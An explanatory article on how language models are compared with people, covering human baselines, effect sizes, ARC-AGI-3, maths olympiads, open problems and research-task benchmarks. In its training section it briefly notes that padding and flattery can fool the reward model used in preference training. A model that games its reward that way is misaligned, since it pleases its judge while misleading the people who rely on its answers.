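# Where language models outperform humans: well-specified reasoning, creativity and persuasion

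## What does it mean to say that a language model outperforms people?

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to produce text of its own. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Researchers compare models with people by giving both the same task. Some tasks are puzzles with a checkable answer, such as a mathematics problem, a program that must pass a set of tests, or the unfamiliar interactive games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks). On other tasks, the result depends on how people respond. For example, a reader rates a story idea for originality, or a voter reports an opinion before and after a conversation. In some contests, models and expert human persuaders compete to shift that opinion further.

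Both kinds of study need a human baseline, the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same task. The puzzles are well-specified tasks, meaning that the researcher states the goal, the permitted moves and the test of success in advance. They usually come with a verifier, which is anything that can check a proposed answer automatically, such as a proof checker, a test suite or an answer key. No verifier exists for a funny story or a persuasive argument.

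### How developers train the models

Training starts with pretraining, in which a network reads an enormous quantity of text and learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one). The result, called a base model, is bad at answering questions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, explains that a base model given a quiz question may well produce more quiz questions, because that is what tends to follow one in the training text. Developers then train the model further. Preference training rewards it for answers that people prefer, though a second network that predicts human taste often does the judging, and padding and flattery can fool that network. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the judge with an automatic check: the model attempts a task, a program tests the result, and a correct answer earns a reward. According to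 the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this method is central to recent systems because many reasoning tasks allow such a check. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose developers rewarded correct answers and correct formatting, and obtained long written chains of reasoning without any data on human preferences. A model trained this way, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, is called a reasoning model. Developers can train a model on puzzles with the same sort of check that later grades it, but for stories and arguments they mostly have to train on what people like.

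### Which people, which conditions, which measure, which statistic

Anyone who compares a model with people has to decide these four things, and a different decision on any one of them can change whether the model outperforms them.

The people may be crowd workers from a site such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, performers with a good record, professional experts, or the best person alive. When IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, it was clear which human it had outperformed. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, contrast that match with language benchmarks, whose builders often estimated the human level vaguely and then treated it as a fixed mark to pass. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose a more careful method, which is to test a demographically representative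 sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education and report what percentage of them the model outperforms. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of skill in designing experiments, sets a much harder standard, which a model could miss even if it outperformed 99% of the adults in such a sample. It used 24 people with research experience in the field of their task. At least two of them attempted each task, and the best human attempt was taken as the reference.

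Conditions include time, tools, pay and preparation. The *TasteVal* experts did 4 to 16 hours of paid background reading, then worked with the same computing budget, time limit and AI coding assistant as the models, but without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build AI agents, two people attempted each task under a soft limit of four hours and could use Anthropic's Claude Code assistant throughout. The AI agent did worse than the stronger of the two human attempts on most tasks. Because those people could use a language model, the result gives little evidence about how unaided people would perform.

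A model's score also depends on its harness, the software that controls what the model sees, remembers and may use during a test. A better harness can raise the score with no change to the model. Burnell and colleagues still prefer to test the model and harness together, since people will use the whole system. They concede that crediting the system with gains from its harness is awkward, like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

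Measures of success differ just as much. When a verifier checks answers, the measure is accuracy, the share of answers that are right. Raters give scores on a scale. Persuasion studies measure a change in another person, such as a shift in attitude or a larger donation, often in percentage points (pp), where one point is one unit on a scale from 0 to 100. Most creativity tests measure divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different ideas or associations from one prompt. Idea diversity is a separate measure of how much the ideas in a set differ from one another, regardless of their quality. Persuasion researchers also measure a persuader's throughput (the amount of text produced in a given time) and claim density (the number of fact-checkable claims in one conversation).

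A question can have an official answer and still be a matter of opinion. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) took 30 items from each of nine benchmarks, most of them on subjective matters such as irony, dark humour and moral permissibility, and put them to 117 people. On average, participants agreed with the official answer 69.7% of the time. On a task about supportive language they agreed 45% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. The answer key for that task marks the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as unsupportive, but participants gave it an average of 69 on a scale where 100 meant definitely supportive. A model that scored 90% against such a key would agree with the key's makers more often than other people do, and it would be odd to call that better social judgement.

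Whether a model outperforms people also depends on which statistic is compared. Suppose that human stories average 50 on a 100-point rating scale with a standard deviation (a measure of the spread of scores around their average) of 15, while a model's stories average 55 with a standard deviation of 5. The model has the higher average, but people do much better in the upper tail, meaning the best performers or outputs in a distribution. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, about one human story in 21 scores above 75, compared with roughly one in 30,000 of the model's.

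Combining several attempts or answers can make either models or people look better than they would with one try. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If a model solves a problem one time in five and its attempts are independent, its pass@10 is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. This figure is useful in practice only if a verifier, or a patient human, can pick out the correct attempt, and it is a poor comparison for the score of a person who had one try. Pooling answers can improve human scores too. If five people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 94% of the time.

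### Effect sizes

Studies that use different scales often report their results as an effect size. Cohen's d is the difference between two group means divided by their pooled standard deviation:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / s, where s = √[((n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)]

Here M₁ and M₂ are the two means, s₁ and s₂ the standard deviations, and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of observations. Small samples tend to exaggerate d. Hedges' g corrects for this by multiplying d by 1 − 3/(4(n₁ + n₂) − 9). Lakens (2013) recommends this formula as the default in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*. With ten people in each group, a d of 0.5 becomes a g of 0.48, but with hundreds in each group, d and g are almost the same.

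By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed these labels and illustrated them with girls' heights. *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019) repeats his examples, in which 0.2 is about the gap between 15- and 16-year-olds and 0.8 the gap between 13- and 18-year-olds. Lakens calls the labels arbitrary and points out that an intervention that reliably reduced suicides with a d of 0.1 would matter a great deal.

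A more intuitive number is the probability of superiority, which here means the chance that a random model output beats a random human one. Suppose both sets of scores follow bell curves with the same standard deviation s. Subtract a random human score from a random model score. The difference also follows a bell curve, with mean M₁ − M₂ and standard deviation s√2, because the variances of the two scores add up. The chance that the difference is above zero is therefore

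P(model beats human) = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For d = 0.5 this is Φ(0.354), or about 64%. An effect that researchers call medium thus leaves the human ahead in more than a third of random pairings. A d of 0.2 gives 56%, and even a "large" 0.8 gives only 71%.

The conversion from d to a probability assumes that the scores follow bell curves. Perugini, Calignano and Pastore (2026), in *Not normal*, simulated thousands of pairs of samples and found that d remained reliable when the scores were lopsided or when one group's spread was five times the other's. But the probability calculated from d was substantially biased, and its error margins too often missed the true value. Ratings and attitudes can easily cluster at one end of a scale, so 64% is best read as an approximation. A researcher with the raw scores can skip the formula, pair model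 scores with human scores, and count how often the model's is higher.

### Why unlike scales mislead

If people answer 90% of questions correctly, a model can lead by at most 10 points. On SuperGLUE, a set of ten language-understanding tasks from 2019, the human baseline was 100% on two tasks, so no model could beat it. The best of the five leading models that Declerck and colleagues compare scored 99.4% on one of these and 98.6% on the other. An attitude scale may leave far more room. If a human persuader moves people from 40 to 45 out of 100, a model could in principle lead by up to 55 points. A model's lead may therefore be smaller on an exam than in persuasion only because the exam leaves less room above the human score.

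Converting to d does not remove the problem, because d depends on how widely scores vary. When scores bunch together near a ceiling, the standard deviation shrinks and d grows. An 8-point lead gives a d of 2 on an exam where scores have a standard deviation of 4, but only 0.32 on an attitude scale with a standard deviation of 25. This roughly sixfold difference comes entirely from the spread of scores, so it does not show that the model is six times better at exams than at persuasion.

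Tests also stop separating one model from another. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) presents a formal model of how benchmarks age, in which a test item is most informative when its difficulty is close to the ability of the systems taking it, and less informative the more it has leaked into training data. A test can stop separating models well before their scores reach 100%. OpenAI reported in 2025 that its models o3 and o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which they had to pick the single correct option. The test's makers later ran a harder format that required picking every correct option, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, suggest that the easier format had hidden o3's improvement over o1.

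One remedy is to put every task on the same human scale. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, define a question's difficulty as −log p to some base, where p is the share of the world's population that would answer it correctly. In base 10, a question that one person in a hundred can answer is at level 2, whatever its subject. Nobody has tested the whole world, so the researchers had a language model extrapolate from the people who had taken tests such as the PISA school assessments, which means the scale itself depends partly on a language model's estimates.

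### What reviewers have found wrong with human baselines

SuperGLUE is a widely cited but flawed comparison of language models and people. Models beat the human baseline on six of its ten tasks, but Declerck and colleagues found that people and models had mostly taken different tests. The models answered every question, while on one task people answered 100, about 3% of the total. People were paid $3.60 an hour on one task and up to $23.75 on others. Their pay is unknown for another task, on which they made errors 18.2% of the time. The answer key also contains errors. One passage says that shower gel is an acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the key gives "true" as the answer to whether washing your hair with it is bad. A model can learn regularities in a flawed key from its training examples, while a careful reader is marked wrong.

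Most of these faults lower the human score, which makes the model look better by comparison, but some raise it. On most SuperGLUE tasks, for example, the human baseline was a majority vote, which usually does better than a typical individual.

Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, found similar gaps in other published baselines. Some omitted the number of participants, how the researchers had recruited them, or how much their scores varied, and one claim that a program had surpassed people at classifying images was based on a single human annotator. They advise researchers to match the test items given to people and programs, run a pilot, check that participants are paying attention, and account for the fact that people, unlike programs, tire and forget. Romero and colleagues, summarizing more recent reviews, still list small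 or convenience samples, different test sets for people and models, and missing error margins.

Reporting standards try to bring such faults into the open. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, wrote one for the reports that AI companies publish on the chemical and biological risks of their models, and three of its items concern human baselines:

- how many people took part, what their qualifications were and how the evaluators recruited them;
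- how well they did, with an error margin, and any difference between their test and the model's;
- how much time they had, what resources they could use and what motivated them to try hard.

The standard's sample text shows why disclosures should include the error margin. In its hypothetical example, 15 experts score 62% on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. A model that scored 70% would beat their average, but with so few experts, that lead could easily be due to who took part. The standard governs only what companies disclose, so a company can comply fully even if it ran its baseline badly.

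Reed and colleagues checked three company reports from spring 2025 against the standard. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave scores for earlier Gemini models on its chemical and biological tests, but none for humans. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, the model outscored the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. They disclose that the comparison was flawed on the virology test, where the experts had taken a harder format than the model.

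## On which reasoning tasks do models now beat human participants?

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark avoided most of these faults. The ARC Prize Foundation paid several hundred members of the public to play the same games as the models, gave both the same information, and released recordings of the human play on 25 of the games. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was completing nearly every level in fewer moves than the typical person who finished it.

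### Games without instructions

The games in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) are played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. In one game the player has to get through a maze with guards and moving patrols. The designers left out letters, numbers, recognizable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", and they tried to make each game unlike any existing video game.

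Players of ARC-AGI-3 get no explanation of what the keys do or what counts as winning. The models get a prompt of five short sentences, which in effect tells them that this is a game and that they should try to win and reply with their next move. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people got the same message. The first level is easy enough to learn from by trying things, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The task is well specified only from the designer's side, because the software automatically checks for a win using a fixed rule that the player has to discover.

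ARC Prize recorded 486 people making 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, and kept 135 of the games. Participants came to a test centre in San Francisco for 90 minutes and received $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they solved. They had one attempt at each game. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them finished every level.

This is what the foundation means when it says that people can solve 100% of the games, not that a typical person can. On the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones used for scoring, 145 of the 342 recorded attempts (42%) ended in a solution. All ten people who played one of these games finished it, while only 2 of the 14 who played another did.

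Players are scored on how few actions they take as well as on whether they succeed. A model's score for each level is (h/a)², where h is the human reference number of actions and a is the number the model takes. A model that needs ten times as many actions as the reference gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and each level's score is capped at 115% so that one lucky shortcut can't lift the score for a whole game.

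ARC Prize has changed the human reference once. At first it was the second-best player's result on each level. But in at least one game, players had to make an early choice blindly, and the wrong one could put the shortest route out of reach, so the second-best result partly measured luck. The foundation switched to the median of the players who completed the level, and says this raised the scores of both people and models by about half a percentage point. The median is easier to beat than the second-best result, but harder to beat than a median of everyone who tried the level, because it excludes people who got stuck.

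The four leading models at launch scored between 0.1% (xAI's Grok 4.20) and 0.5% (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6). Six months later, Astra's score depended heavily on its harness. In the standard harness, the model carries forward from one turn to the next only what it writes in its visible reply. The provider's harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compresses the conversation when it grows long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and the cost of a run at each setting for how much the model reasons:

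| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it treats every company's model alike. The provider's harness seems fairer for comparing models with people, since a person who has worked out what a key does will normally remember it on the next turn. The foundation also tried a third setup that let Astra write and run its own programs, and Astra built a maze solver and a tool for predicting patrols. The human players had no such tools, or even a scratch pad, so that run is weak evidence about who reasons better.

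In the maximum-effort run with the provider's harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human reference on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after models learned to finish the games. However, the measure helped the model because it counts only moves inside the game, so a model can reason at any length between moves without penalty. The human participants had a soft limit of 20 minutes per game, and ARC Prize paid them a bonus for solving games but nothing extra for using fewer moves. Participants who wanted the bonus therefore had good reason to try moves quickly and see what happened.

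People cost far less than Astra. ARC Prize puts their cost at about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses, while Astra's best run cost about $342 for each of the 55 games in the test set. If people solved those games as often as they solved the public ones, each solved game would cost about $35 in fees and bonuses, about a tenth of Astra's cost per game.

OpenAI could have trained Astra on similar games. ARC Prize believes something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, which used static puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 once referred to the puzzles' colours by the correct code numbers, although the prompt had not mentioned them. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation deliberately made the private games different from the public ones, so Astra is unlikely to have relied on memorized solutions. It is harder to rule out that Astra practised on many invented games of the same general type.

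### Gathering evidence and drawing conclusions

An ARC-AGI-3 score combines the ability to find out how a game works with the ability to use that knowledge well. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, measured the two separately with a much simpler game. The player has four buttons, and each press shows red or green. One button shows red 90% of the time and the other three show it 50% of the time. The player gets between 2 and 15 presses, with up to three buttons blocked on any turn, and then has to name the button that favours red. Only this final answer counts. The researchers recruited 50 people for a one-hour competition, and 46 of them played all 100 games. They also gave a text version to a range of language models.

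A perfect player would always press the available button most likely to be the biased one, name the likeliest button at the end, and be right in 67.8% of games. To see where real players fell short, the researchers calculated how often a perfect reasoner would have found the right button from the evidence each player had collected. The difference between that figure and 67.8% is the shortfall from gathering evidence badly. The rest of the player's shortfall comes from drawing the wrong conclusion from that evidence.

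People lost 1.5 points in gathering evidence and 5.8 in drawing conclusions, which left them correct about 61% of the time. Models with extended reasoning did almost as well, at about 60%, but they lost more in gathering evidence (5.1 points on average) than in drawing conclusions (2.9).

Eight of the models played both with and without extended reasoning. Extended reasoning cut the loss from bad conclusions by 10.9 points on average, and several models then matched or exceeded the human participants at drawing conclusions. It cut the loss from badly chosen presses by only 3.0 points, and every model remained worse than people at choosing what to press. The models did reason at length about presses. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for example, wrote roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens when choosing presses, compared with 2,000 to 5,000 when choosing an answer. Unlike the human participants, models could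 waste a turn on a blocked button, but the pattern held when the researchers excluded the games where this happened.

Astra's efficient play on ARC-AGI-3 seems to conflict with this, since a player who explores badly wastes moves. One possible explanation is that the button game tested older models, including GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, which OpenAI released a year before Astra. Another is that ARC-AGI-3 has no randomness, so a player can learn what a key does from a single press, whereas a button that shows red twice in a row may still be one of the ordinary ones. Telling these explanations apart would require testing newer models on the button game.

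### From analogies to olympiads

Claims that language models reason better than people go back at least to 2023, when Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 had done better than university students on two kinds of analogy problem. In one, the task was to work out what ijk should change to if abc changes to abd. The other was a text version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people pick the shape missing from a three-by-three grid. The result was surprising at the time because GPT-3 had no special training for either. Such models later had more trouble than people did with altered versions of the letter problems. Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, add that programs trained on large sets of matrix problems often succeed by picking up superficial regularities.

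Ahn and colleagues tested people on 75 of the original ARC puzzles, which require inferring a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applying it to a new grid. In a supervised session, 40 people recruited through a university job board solved about 90%. Online, 220 crowd workers solved about 80%, even after the researchers had removed those who solved ten or fewer. A model that scored 85% on these puzzles would therefore have outperformed the online group but not the supervised one.

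Contests leave less doubt about people's skill and effort. At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), contestants under 20 write full proofs for six problems, each worth seven points, in two sessions of four and a half hours. At the 2026 contest in Shanghai, seven of the 666 contestants scored the maximum of 42, according to GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*. Models from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, also scored 42. The organizers gave the companies the problems after the students had finished, set a time limit, and graded the answers. Xiaohongshu said that the rules prohibited human help. An American investor then gave the problems to four other models, outside the official process, and reported that each scored 42.

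The models therefore beat 659 students and tied with seven, which was the best result possible. The students they beat were among the best in the world for their age. Each country sends up to six students, and the International Mathematical Olympiad's *Team Score Distribution* shows that scores can vary widely even within a strong team. The United States, for example, came second with individual scores of 42, 42, 39, 37, 26 and 21.

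Two years earlier, a Google system had taken two to three days to solve four of the six problems. In 2025, models from Google and OpenAI solved five within the students' time limit. According to the blog post *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI said that its model had no tools or internet access and was not built specially for the contest. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* reports that the IMO's president said the organization could not check how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had helped.

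The 2025 result was also less informative than it looked. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* points out that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was far harder than any it had solved. Publicly available models did much worse on the same problems, and the best of them scored below 40% even though they beat the top 1% of human participants in other competitions, according to *MathArena* (2025). Full marks in 2026 are stronger evidence because that year's models solved the hard problems too.

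In programming contests, a computer runs and marks each entry. At the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three students had five hours for 12 problems, and the best team solved 11. OpenAI's entry solved all 12 in the same time, and Google's solved 10. In July 2025, the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak finished first, ahead of OpenAI's model in second, in the heuristic division of the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo. Invited finalists had ten hours to write a program for an optimization problem with no known best answer, so the organizers ranked entries by how good their solutions were.

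An olympiad problem has a known solution that a well-prepared teenager can find in an afternoon. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, quoted by Scientific American, remembers that when he arrived at Cambridge with an IMO gold medal, he could not help the researchers there.

### Open problems in mathematics

For an open problem, the human baseline is the whole profession rather than a group of recruited participants, and in some cases mathematicians have been trying for more than a century. A list of open problems contains only what people have failed to solve and leaves out the questions they settled quickly. A model that solves one has done something new, but comparing it with mathematicians in general requires knowing how fast they were solving such problems without it.

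djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, made this comparison in December. Ranking problems by how often papers mention them, djbinder found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the profession averaged less than one a year and never managed more than four. Some of the recent solutions came from people with heavy AI assistance, so the count is partly one of mathematicians with AI against mathematicians without it. Even so, a more than sixtyfold increase in pace is far too large to put down to a good year.

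Counts of solved problems can overstate progress. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website of problems posed by Paul Erdős, and 111 of them changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025. Some of these had been solved years earlier, and somebody had only found or confirmed the old solution (Quanta Magazine, 2026). This is a good reason to rank problems by mentions, since a much-discussed problem is less likely to have a forgotten solution.

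OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026 gives a better idea of how often a model fails. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to a model and published results on 372. OpenAI described 63% of these results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. By that count, the model fully solved about 234 problems, or 6% of those posed. OpenAI withdrew three proofs within days and repaired 14. The model's failure to fully solve the other 94% is not evidence that mathematicians are better, since they had not solved those problems either.

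Counterexamples make up only about a fifth of the AI results, although it once seemed plausible that AI was mainly good at finding them, since a computer can try many cases and needs only one to work. Leech and colleagues counted 21% of the October results as counterexamples. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

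Some of these results lack a proof that a computer can check, so people have to grade them. In June 2026, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard for an effort called First Proof, where they graded four AI systems' answers to ten difficult problems. Johnson, in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, reported that seven of the ten problems received a passing grade. This result combines all four systems, so it may overstate how well any one of them did. The graders passed a proof if its flaws were minor and easy to fix, the standard by which journals accept papers with small revisions. Some answers were borderline, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

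There was no such doubt about the most famous result. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. It says that, apart from one well-understood family, all the function's zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of code rather than an ordinary paper. The code is in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

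Mathematicians had certified the proof by the next day. As the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains, they had to establish four things:

- The statement of the hypothesis was right. It came from Mathlib, the standard library of mathematics in Lean, where experts had already vetted it.
- The code compiled without errors. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
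- The code proved that statement and not a subtly different one. Two independent tools confirmed the match.
- Every step was valid. Several separately written checkers accepted the proof, including two that come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

Experts had not expected this so soon. That October, the mathematician Terence Tao had said on a podcast that the problem was beyond current AI, and had guessed that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050 (Zador, *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*). It is harder to say how much of the credit belongs to the model. Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in McBurnett, *After the heroes*, 2026), which suggests that their contributions were more equal earlier on.

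Some philosophers and mathematicians object that a proof nobody can read is not much of an achievement. This one would fill about 60,000 pages if written out, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. In November Buzzard said of the hypothesis that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that a proof has to be something people can share, follow and learn from, so Alpöge's code does not count as one.

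The objection is a serious one about what mathematics is for, but mathematicians still have an answer to the question they had been asking since 1859, whether the hypothesis is true. De Toffoli and Duede do show that finding a proof and explaining it are separate skills, and the Lean checkers test only whether the proof is correct.

### What "narrow" can still mean

Models now work out unfamiliar games, win programming contests and solve problems across most areas of mathematics. That makes them hard to call narrow in the old sense of an AI system that did one job, as Deep Blue did with chess. Their methods also cross specialties. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of his, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from dynamical systems. He found it in two of OpenAI's October solutions,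 to problems that in his view "could not be farther apart".

In its ARC-AGI-3 paper, the ARC Prize Foundation proposed a different boundary. It argued that reasoning models can automate a field when their training covered enough knowledge of the field and the field has an exact measure of correctness. Astra's result has weakened the case for the first condition, because the foundation had designed the games to require almost no prior knowledge. The second condition has held up better. There are definite tests for whether a player has finished a level, a program works or a proof is valid in Lean, and even olympiad graders follow a marking scheme.

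If these models are still narrow, it is because their successes have been on problems with checkable results, not because the subjects were few or the problems easy. That is a much weaker limitation than "narrow" suggests, since much valuable work in mathematics, software and engineering also has results that somebody can check. The AtCoder final and the button game fit this description less well, because contestants in the AtCoder final could always improve on a working answer, and even a perfect player of the button game would have been wrong about a third of the time. These are also the only two comparisons here in which people kept some advantage, although both involved models from 2025.

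## How much of the reasoning advantage comes from breadth, speed and search?

A language model can beat people at a checkable task without reasoning any better than they do. It may have read more about the subject, worked faster, or made so many attempts that one was almost certain to succeed. Reading and speed help little in ARC-AGI-3, where the games require almost no prior knowledge and the score depends on the number of moves, not the time taken. They matter more in most other comparisons, and a few experiments give some idea of how much.

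### Breadth of knowledge

Wide reading should help most in a field too large for anyone to keep up with. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, using a benchmark called BrainBench. They took 200 abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience* and prepared a second version of each that was coherent but reported a substantially different result. The task was to pick the real abstract.

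The 15 language models averaged 81.4%, and every one beat the 171 neuroscientists' average of 63.4%. Guessing would have given 50%. When the researchers counted only the answers of people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on the item, the human score rose to just 66.2%. The researchers measured how well each model predicted the words of the two abstracts and counted the better-predicted abstract as its answer, so the models did not have to state or explain a choice.

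Several further checks suggest that the models' lead came from what they had absorbed in training:

- The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences that differed between the two versions. They must therefore have used the background and methods as well, and were not just spotting awkwardly altered sentences.
- A standard test for memorized text found no sign that the models had stored the abstracts.
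- Models with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) did about as well as much larger ones, although small models are usually weaker at reasoning.
- A model that the researchers trained further on neuroscience papers did better still. This comes closest to isolating breadth, since little had changed except how much neuroscience the model had read.

The models also seem to have reached their answers differently from people. Neuroscientists and models mostly struggled with different items. The correlation between human and model difficulty was only 0.15, compared with 0.75 between models. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on scientific text in reverse order, which is not how any neuroscientist learns the subject, also excelled at BrainBench. The paper concludes that language models are general learners of patterns.

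Luo and colleagues report an effect size of d = 9.27, more than ten times Cohen's threshold for a large effect. An 18-point lead gives a d that large only if the standard deviation of the scores is about two points, which is plausible for the averages of 15 similar models. The neuroscientists answered about six items each, so chance alone would give their individual scores a standard deviation of about 20 points. Dividing the lead by that figure would give a d below 1.

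GPQA is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry from 2023. Experts in the relevant field answered 65% of the questions correctly, while skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly even with unrestricted access to the web, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*. The 31-point gap shows how much the test depends on specialist knowledge. A model trained on a wide range of text in all three sciences should easily beat a physicist on the chemistry questions. But breadth across subjects cannot explain a lead over the experts, who answered questions only in their own field.

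Neither test is still useful for comparing people with models. On GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions, GPT-3.5 scored 31%. By September 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, 95.5%, and Vals AI had stopped testing new models on it because scores had bunched near the top. Artificial Analysis reports a score of 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra.

The experts' 65%, which is often compared with such scores, comes from the full set of questions. The Diamond subset includes only questions that the experts got right and that at most one in three non-experts did. This selection guarantees a high expert score and a low non-expert one. The benchmark index labindex lists an expert score of 81.3% on Diamond, which is the better comparison. It also cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 8% of the questions may be invalid. If so, someone who solved every valid question and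 guessed the rest would score about 94%, so differences of a few points between leading models near that score mean very little.

Vals AI tested some models with and without extended reasoning, which helps separate the effect of knowledge from that of reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 79.6% without it and 85.9% with it, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, rose from 67.4% to 75.3%. Extended reasoning took Opus 4.5 from close to the experts' score to above it. This separation is rough because Vals AI prompted the models for some steps in both cases.

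### Speed and the time limit

Gemini 3.1 Pro took about 66 seconds per GPQA question, while the non-experts spent more than half an hour on average. Accuracy scores don't reflect this difference, but speed can decide a contest that has a deadline.

RE-Bench, which the research organization METR published in November 2024, tested people and AI agents at several time limits. It has seven open-ended tasks in machine-learning research, such as making code run faster on a graphics chip. Each task begins with a working but mediocre solution, which scores 0, and a strong reference solution scores 1. METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 human experts and gave the same tasks to agents built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview.

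With two hours each, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. METR added up the time across separate attempts, so the experts' 32-hour score is the best of four eight-hour attempts rather than the result of one person working for 32 hours. The agents divided the same total into many shorter attempts.

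The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as the experts. An expert has to read the task and understand the existing code before improving anything, which uses up much of a two-hour contest. The agents made quick gains but then benefited much less from extra hours.

The deadline can decide who wins such a contest. Suppose an agent scores 0.4 after two hours and gains 0.05 each time the budget doubles, while a person scores 0.1 after two hours but gains 0.25 with each doubling. The agent would lead until about 5 hours and 40 minutes. After that the person would lead, by 0.6 to 0.5 at eight hours and by 1.1 to 0.6 at 32 hours.

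Which time limit matters depends on the work. The two-hour result is more relevant to someone who needs a fix within a few hours, but for a month of research it matters more which score is still rising. The agents in RE-Bench are also two years old. METR's 2026 estimates suggest that models can now complete far longer tasks, so any crossover on this kind of work has probably moved well beyond eight hours.

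### Repeated attempts

Speed also lets a model try the same problem many times. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

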